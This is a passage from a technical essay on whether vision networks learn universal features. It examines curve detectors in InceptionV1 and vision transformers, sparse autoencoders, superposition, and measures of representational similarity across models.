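The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. Repeating the factorisation on the same model from a different random start gave a median score of 0.84, which serves as a practical ceiling. The most universal dimension reached about 64% of it. The ceiling is high because these repeats used the same trained model, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that retraining alone would reduce the agreement considerably. The scores are also averages across models, so a score near 0.5 could mean a moderate match in every model or an excellent match in half of them.

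Dimensions from trained models scored 0.196 on average, compared with 0.030 for random noise and 0.031 for the raw pixels of the photographs. Dimensions from untrained networks averaged only 0.047 when compared with trained models, but 0.223 when compared with each other, slightly higher than the average for trained models. Similar designs applied to the same photographs can therefore produce a good deal of agreement before any learning takes place, so agreement between networks is not enough to show that they learned the same features. The low score between trained and untrained networks shows that training leads to a different set of shared dimensions.

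Those learned dimensions mostly represent objects. Raters looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They could find no common property in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared an object or concept, sometimes together with a similar appearance. This is evidence against the idea that networks have only simple early features in common. But a dimension's universality had almost no relation to its importance to the model, measured by how much it contributed to the model's table of similarities.

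Among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task, convolutional networks, transformers and two smaller groups showed no statistically significant difference in how universal their dimensions were. However, the confidence interval is wide, and architecture could account for anywhere from none to 29% of the variation. The comparison also uses each group's average score, and a group could score well because its models agree mostly with each other. Scores recalculated using only models from other architecture classes correlated at 0.83 with the originals, so much of the agreement does cross architectures.

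The training task made more difference. The set included 25 ResNet50 networks trained on the same images, each for a different task. The groups trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise had the fewest. Even the best of these groups averaged only 0.12, below the median of 0.22 for all models. In a separate comparison of four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, about half as much as those trained on varied objects. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. That seems fair for the full set, but a network with a narrow task or narrow training data has less in common with the rest.

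### Earlier layers and curve detectors

The penultimate layer is a poor place to look for curve detectors, which occur much earlier. Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis 10%, 50% and 90% of the way to that layer. Average universality was 0.377, 0.349 and 0.243, compared with 0.196 at the penultimate layer. At the earliest depth, raters judged only 3% of the dimensions to be about objects or concepts alone, and another 14% to mix concepts with appearance.

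This fits the decline that Li and colleagues found in most of AlexNet's layers, and is what we would expect if early features such as curve detectors recur more reliably than later ones. But the comparison between depths is loose, because the researchers scored each depth only against the same depth in other models. The untrained controls cover only the penultimate layer, so some of the higher agreement in early layers may come from the photographs and the architectures rather than from learning.

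These scores also don't show whether curve detectors are part of the agreement. InceptionV1's curve detectors are a little over a third of the way through the network, between the first two sampled depths. More importantly, each dimension groups whole photographs. A photograph of a bicycle contains curves in every orientation, so a detector for one orientation does little to distinguish it from a photograph of a cup. All 162 models could have a full family of curve detectors without any of the 50 dimensions reflecting it, and the early agreement could come mostly from colour and brightness.

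### Comparing weights

All of these measurements compare activity, so they can't show whether networks compute their features in the same way. Guth and Ménard (2024) ran one of the few tests that concern weights in *On the Universality of Neural Encodings in CNNs*. They compared VGG-type networks trained to classify photographs from different datasets.

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so Guth and Ménard aligned the networks' channels before comparing their weights. They also separated how the weights vary across a neuron's spatial window from how the weights combine channels. They then calculated the covariance of the weights in each layer, which describes how the weights vary together across the layer's neurons. The main directions of this variation, called eigenvectors, were very similar across datasets for a range of layers.

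This makes it less likely that the similarities between networks are specific to ImageNet, at least for natural photographs and this type of architecture. But the measure compares statistical summaries of whole layers, and layers with different individual neurons can have the same covariance. Two networks could therefore score as very similar even if only one had neurons tuned to single curves. The result is therefore weaker than the evidence Olah and colleagues wanted for shared circuits.

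## Is the single neuron the right thing to compare?

Matching neurons one by one assumes that two networks with the same feature each have a neuron for it. This assumption fails if the networks use superposition and spread each feature over several neurons, because they can then represent exactly the same features without having any neurons that match.

Suppose two networks represent the same features, which are independent and have equal variance. One network has a neuron that adds up features 1 and 2, and the other has a neuron that adds up features 2 and 3. The neurons share one of their two features, so their correlation is 0.5. If instead one network has a neuron for one feature and the other has a neuron that adds up n features, including that one, the correlation is 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features and less than 0.5 for five or more. Li and colleagues counted the neurons that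 had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, so some of those neurons could carry features that both networks have.

### Separating the features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes a layer's activations x at one position, a list with one number per neuron, and rewrites them as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a learned direction, each f measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. There are usually several times as many directions as neurons, so many combinations of directions could give the same x. Training therefore also requires sparsity, meaning that only a few f values may be above zero at once. Some SAEs keep the largest few and set the rest to zero, while others add a penalty that grows with the sum of the f values. Nobody specifies the features in advance. The method relies on real features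 being sparse too, as most photographs, for example, contain no cats.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested whether SAEs reveal agreement that superposition hides. They first trained toy networks to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and reconstruct them, with two networks of each size starting from different random weights. The two networks mixed their shared features differently, and almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5.

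The researchers then trained a separate SAE on each network and matched the SAE features instead of the neurons. The scores rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. The score approached the maximum of 1 with 32 neurons, where both networks represented nearly all 64 features. The score fell for the networks with eight neurons, possibly because the two networks shared few features.

The results for real vision networks were mixed. The researchers trained pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of vision transformers on ImageNet, again changing only the starting weights. SAE features matched better than neurons in both of the transformer layers they tested and in a late layer of ResNet50, but worse in a middle layer of ResNet50. The researchers suggest that this middle layer's features are simple and already fairly separate, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits. Counting convolutional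 layers, this layer is about 42% of the way through the network, not far past the relative depth of InceptionV1's curve detectors. For features like these, the neuron may be a reasonable unit to compare.

A higher score also doesn't prove that the SAEs uncovered the networks' own features, since an SAE might construct new ones, as Longon and colleagues acknowledge. When they used linear regression to predict one network's SAE features from the other's, the scores were lower than for raw neurons in every case except the largest toy networks.

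### Scores for whole layers

Comparing whole layers does not avoid the problem. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, wrote a layer's activations as y = Az, where z lists the strengths of n features and A describes how m neurons mix them. Many measures start from how similarly a network responds to two images, i and j. That similarity is

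yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀ G zⱼ, where G = AᵀA

The result depends on G, so it depends on how the features are mixed as well as on the features themselves. If two networks with m neurons each mix the same n features in unrelated random ways, two common measures give an expected score of about m/(m + n). With 100 neurons each and 1,000 shared features, the score would be about 0.09.

In simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than pairs with identical features, if the identical pair represented those features with fewer neurons. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean that two networks share more features. Linear regression has the same problem, because weighted sums of neurons cannot isolate every feature when there are more features than neurons. This may be one reason why Li and colleagues could not predict the neurons in AlexNet's later layers.

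But random mixing is a worst case, and networks with similar designs and training may mix their features in similar ways. Liu and colleagues themselves note that animals of different species have neurons with strikingly similar tuning, which suggests that some prominent features, possibly including curves, reliably get neurons of their own.

The researchers also compared pretrained vision models from the DINO and CLIP families. In most comparisons, SAE features from one model predicted the other's activations better than raw neurons did. But they had trained these SAEs partly to reconstruct the other model's activations, which gave the SAE features an advantage. The result is consistent with superposition, but it does not measure how much agreement superposition obscured.

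### New curve features in InceptionV1

Gorton applied an SAE to the branch of mixed3b where InceptionV1's curve detectors are concentrated, using eight times as many features as neurons. Gorton then tested the features on drawn curves, as the Distill team had done with the neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to orientations that fell between the neurons' peaks. A search of another network's neurons could likewise miss some of its curve features.

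Neuron 3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the Distill team had described it as a "double curve" detector. The SAE also split this neuron, mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and that of each single-curve feature grew.

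This supports the view that the neuron combines two ordinary curve features. It also shows that the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses, which complicates counting the features two networks share. Gorton presented these results as early examples, not a systematic survey, and they concern only InceptionV1.

### Curve features in vision transformers

The 2020 reports covered only convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looks for features in three transformers: one trained on labelled images, one (CLIP) on images with captions, and one (DINOv2) on images alone. The researchers trained SAEs on every layer and annotated 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found SAE features easier to interpret than neurons.

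The researchers used this manual inspection to find curve features in the second layer of the label-trained model. They drew curves at many angles and curvatures and recorded each feature's strongest response at each angle. Each feature responded most strongly to one angle, and together the features covered all angles. The researchers report no such tuning curves for CLIP or DINOv2, so the evidence for curve detectors in transformers comes from one model.

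The researchers picked features that already looked like curve detectors, so it is not very surprising that each one preferred an angle. The features' full coverage of angles is more informative, as it was for high-low frequency detectors. But the study does not report how the features respond to straight lines or sharp corners, and those responses were some of the best evidence that InceptionV1's neurons detect curvature.

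The two kinds of network also treat position differently. In a convolutional network, a curve detector responds in much the same way wherever the curve is. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, 16 pixels wide in this model, and the patches exchange information in each layer. One first-layer feature fires when an L-shaped corner fits within a patch, but not when the same corner is split between patches. The researchers drew their test curves inside patches, so the test does not show whether the curve features have the same weakness.

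The patches also limit the size of the curves. InceptionV1's detectors respond most strongly to arcs with a 60-pixel radius, and across a 16-pixel patch such an arc departs from a straight line by only about half a pixel. The transformer's features therefore probably respond to much tighter curves, at least in this test. Both networks seem to detect curves by orientation, but their features are not the same in the strict sense of responding alike to the same image.

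The researchers also traced how the transformer builds a third-layer feature for upward-arching curves. Colour-contrast features feed a line detector, which feeds a simpler curve detector. That curve detector combines with line detectors to produce the final feature. InceptionV1 follows a similar sequence. But they averaged each feature over all patches to keep the circuit simple, so they could not check whether the smaller segments lie along the path of the larger curve, as they do in InceptionV1. The analysis also covers only one example.

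### One set of features for several models

Researchers who train a separate SAE on each network must work out which features correspond. This is difficult because, as Liu and colleagues note, SAEs trained on identical data can learn different features. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) instead trained one set of 6,144 features on three models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on images with captions) and a transformer trained on labelled images.

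Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into feature strengths, and its own decoder, which does the reverse. At each training step, the researchers picked one model at random, encoded its activations, and used the feature strengths to reconstruct the activations of all three models. The training error is the sum of the three reconstruction errors, so a feature is most useful if it describes something that all three models represent.

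To measure sharing, the researchers counted how often each feature fired in each model. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's firings that came from model i, and M is the number of models, its firing entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_M log p_M) / log M

A feature that fires equally often in all three models scores 1, and a feature that fires in only one scores 0. One that fires equally often in two models and never in the third scores 0.63. More than 1,000 features scored near 1, and a second group clustered around 0.6.

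Two models could use a feature equally often but on different images, so the researchers also measured how often a feature fired in all three models together. For roughly the 100 most important features, 50% to 80% of firings were shared. The share was lower for less important features, and across all features it was 27% for DINOv2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the label-trained model.

Thasarathan and colleagues found that features that fired together more often also tended to be more important, with a correlation of 0.63. Mahner and colleagues found almost no such relationship. Part of the difference may be that Thasarathan and colleagues' measure of importance depends on a feature's average activation. A feature that fires often will tend to have a higher average and more chances to fire in all three models.

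Joint training makes it hard to say how much the models would agree without it. When the researchers compared the shared features with those from SAEs trained on each model separately, only 23% to 38% had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.5). They conclude that joint training can find shared features that separate training misses. It could also be pushing the SAE towards features that suit all three models reasonably well but none exactly.

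One of the shared features responds to curves. Its visualizations showed curves in all three models, which tended to be larger in DINOv2. But the feature comes from the models' final layers, and the researchers did not measure its orientation tuning. As with the 2020 sightings, the evidence is mainly pictures, and all three models are transformers.

### One continuous curve feature

SAEs represent each feature as a single direction, which may not suit curves, because orientation changes continuously and so there is no natural number of curve features. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single directions with blocks, which are groups of directions that switch on and off together. A block's overall strength shows whether something is present, and the balance between its directions shows which version.

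In InceptionV1, they found a single block of 16 directions that was active for curves of every orientation. As they rotated a drawn curve through a full turn, the block's activity traced a closed loop. They broke this loop down into Fourier components, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn:

m(θ) = (a₁ cos θ + b₁ sin θ) + (a₂ cos 2θ + b₂ sin 2θ) + (a₃ cos 3θ + b₃ sin 3θ) + …

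Here θ is the curve's orientation, and each a and b is a direction within the block. The first three components accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% in total. The first distinguishes all orientations. The second repeats every 180 degrees, so it is the same for an arc and that arc turned upside down. The third repeats every 120 degrees.

Any response to orientation can be written as a sum of enough waves, so the researchers checked that the smaller components were real. They kept the first component of the network's response, replaced the rest with equally strong random noise, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third components then each accounted for only about 0.04% of the variance.

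Fel and colleagues argue that the curve neurons and Gorton's SAE features are slices of this one continuous feature. An SAE has to limit the number of active directions, so it covers the loop with many directions that each handle a narrow range of orientations. On this view, the layer does represent the orientations that fall in the gaps between neurons, because neighbouring neurons carry them together.

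Even so, the individual neurons are not arbitrary. InceptionV1 sets negative values to zero separately for each neuron, and the weights of later layers connect to particular neurons. The block analysis describes the information the layer holds, but not how later layers use it. Longon and colleagues also cite evidence that neurons with similar tuning recur across models, which we would not expect if each network split its features among neurons at random.

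Still, a continuous feature can make matching neurons misleading. Suppose a curve detector in one network responds to orientation θ with strength cos θ, and a detector in another network with strength cos(θ − 45°). (Real neurons can't output negative values, which this example ignores.) We can rewrite the second response as

cos(θ − 45°) ≈ 0.71 cos θ + 0.71 sin θ

Over a full turn, cos θ and sin θ are uncorrelated and vary equally, so the correlation between the two detectors is 0.71. Both responses are weighted sums of cos θ and sin θ, so they lie in the same two-dimensional plane. If one network had detectors at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and the other at 45, 135, 225 and 315, the best pairing would have an average correlation of only 0.71, even though we could calculate either network's responses exactly from the other's.

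More sharply tuned detectors would match less well. If each detector's response contained the three Fourier components in the proportions that Fel and colleagues found, two detectors 45 degrees apart would have a correlation of

(0.59 cos 45° + 0.18 cos 90° + 0.12 cos 135°) / 0.89 ≈ 0.37

By Li and colleagues' correlation threshold of 0.5, these detectors would not count as counterparts. The effect is much smaller for complete families. If both networks had ten evenly spaced detectors, every detector would be within 18 degrees of one in the other network, and the same calculation would give a correlation of at least 0.87. These figures assume isolated curves spread evenly over all orientations, so correlations on photographs would differ.

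This suggests testing universality by comparing how networks represent the whole range of curve orientations, instead of matching individual detectors. That is an inference, because Fel and colleagues did not compare InceptionV1's curve block with one from another network. Finding a closed loop in a second network would be weak evidence of universality, since any network that represents every curve orientation smoothly and distinctly must have one. A similar split between the Fourier components would be stronger evidence, because networks could represent orientation without it.
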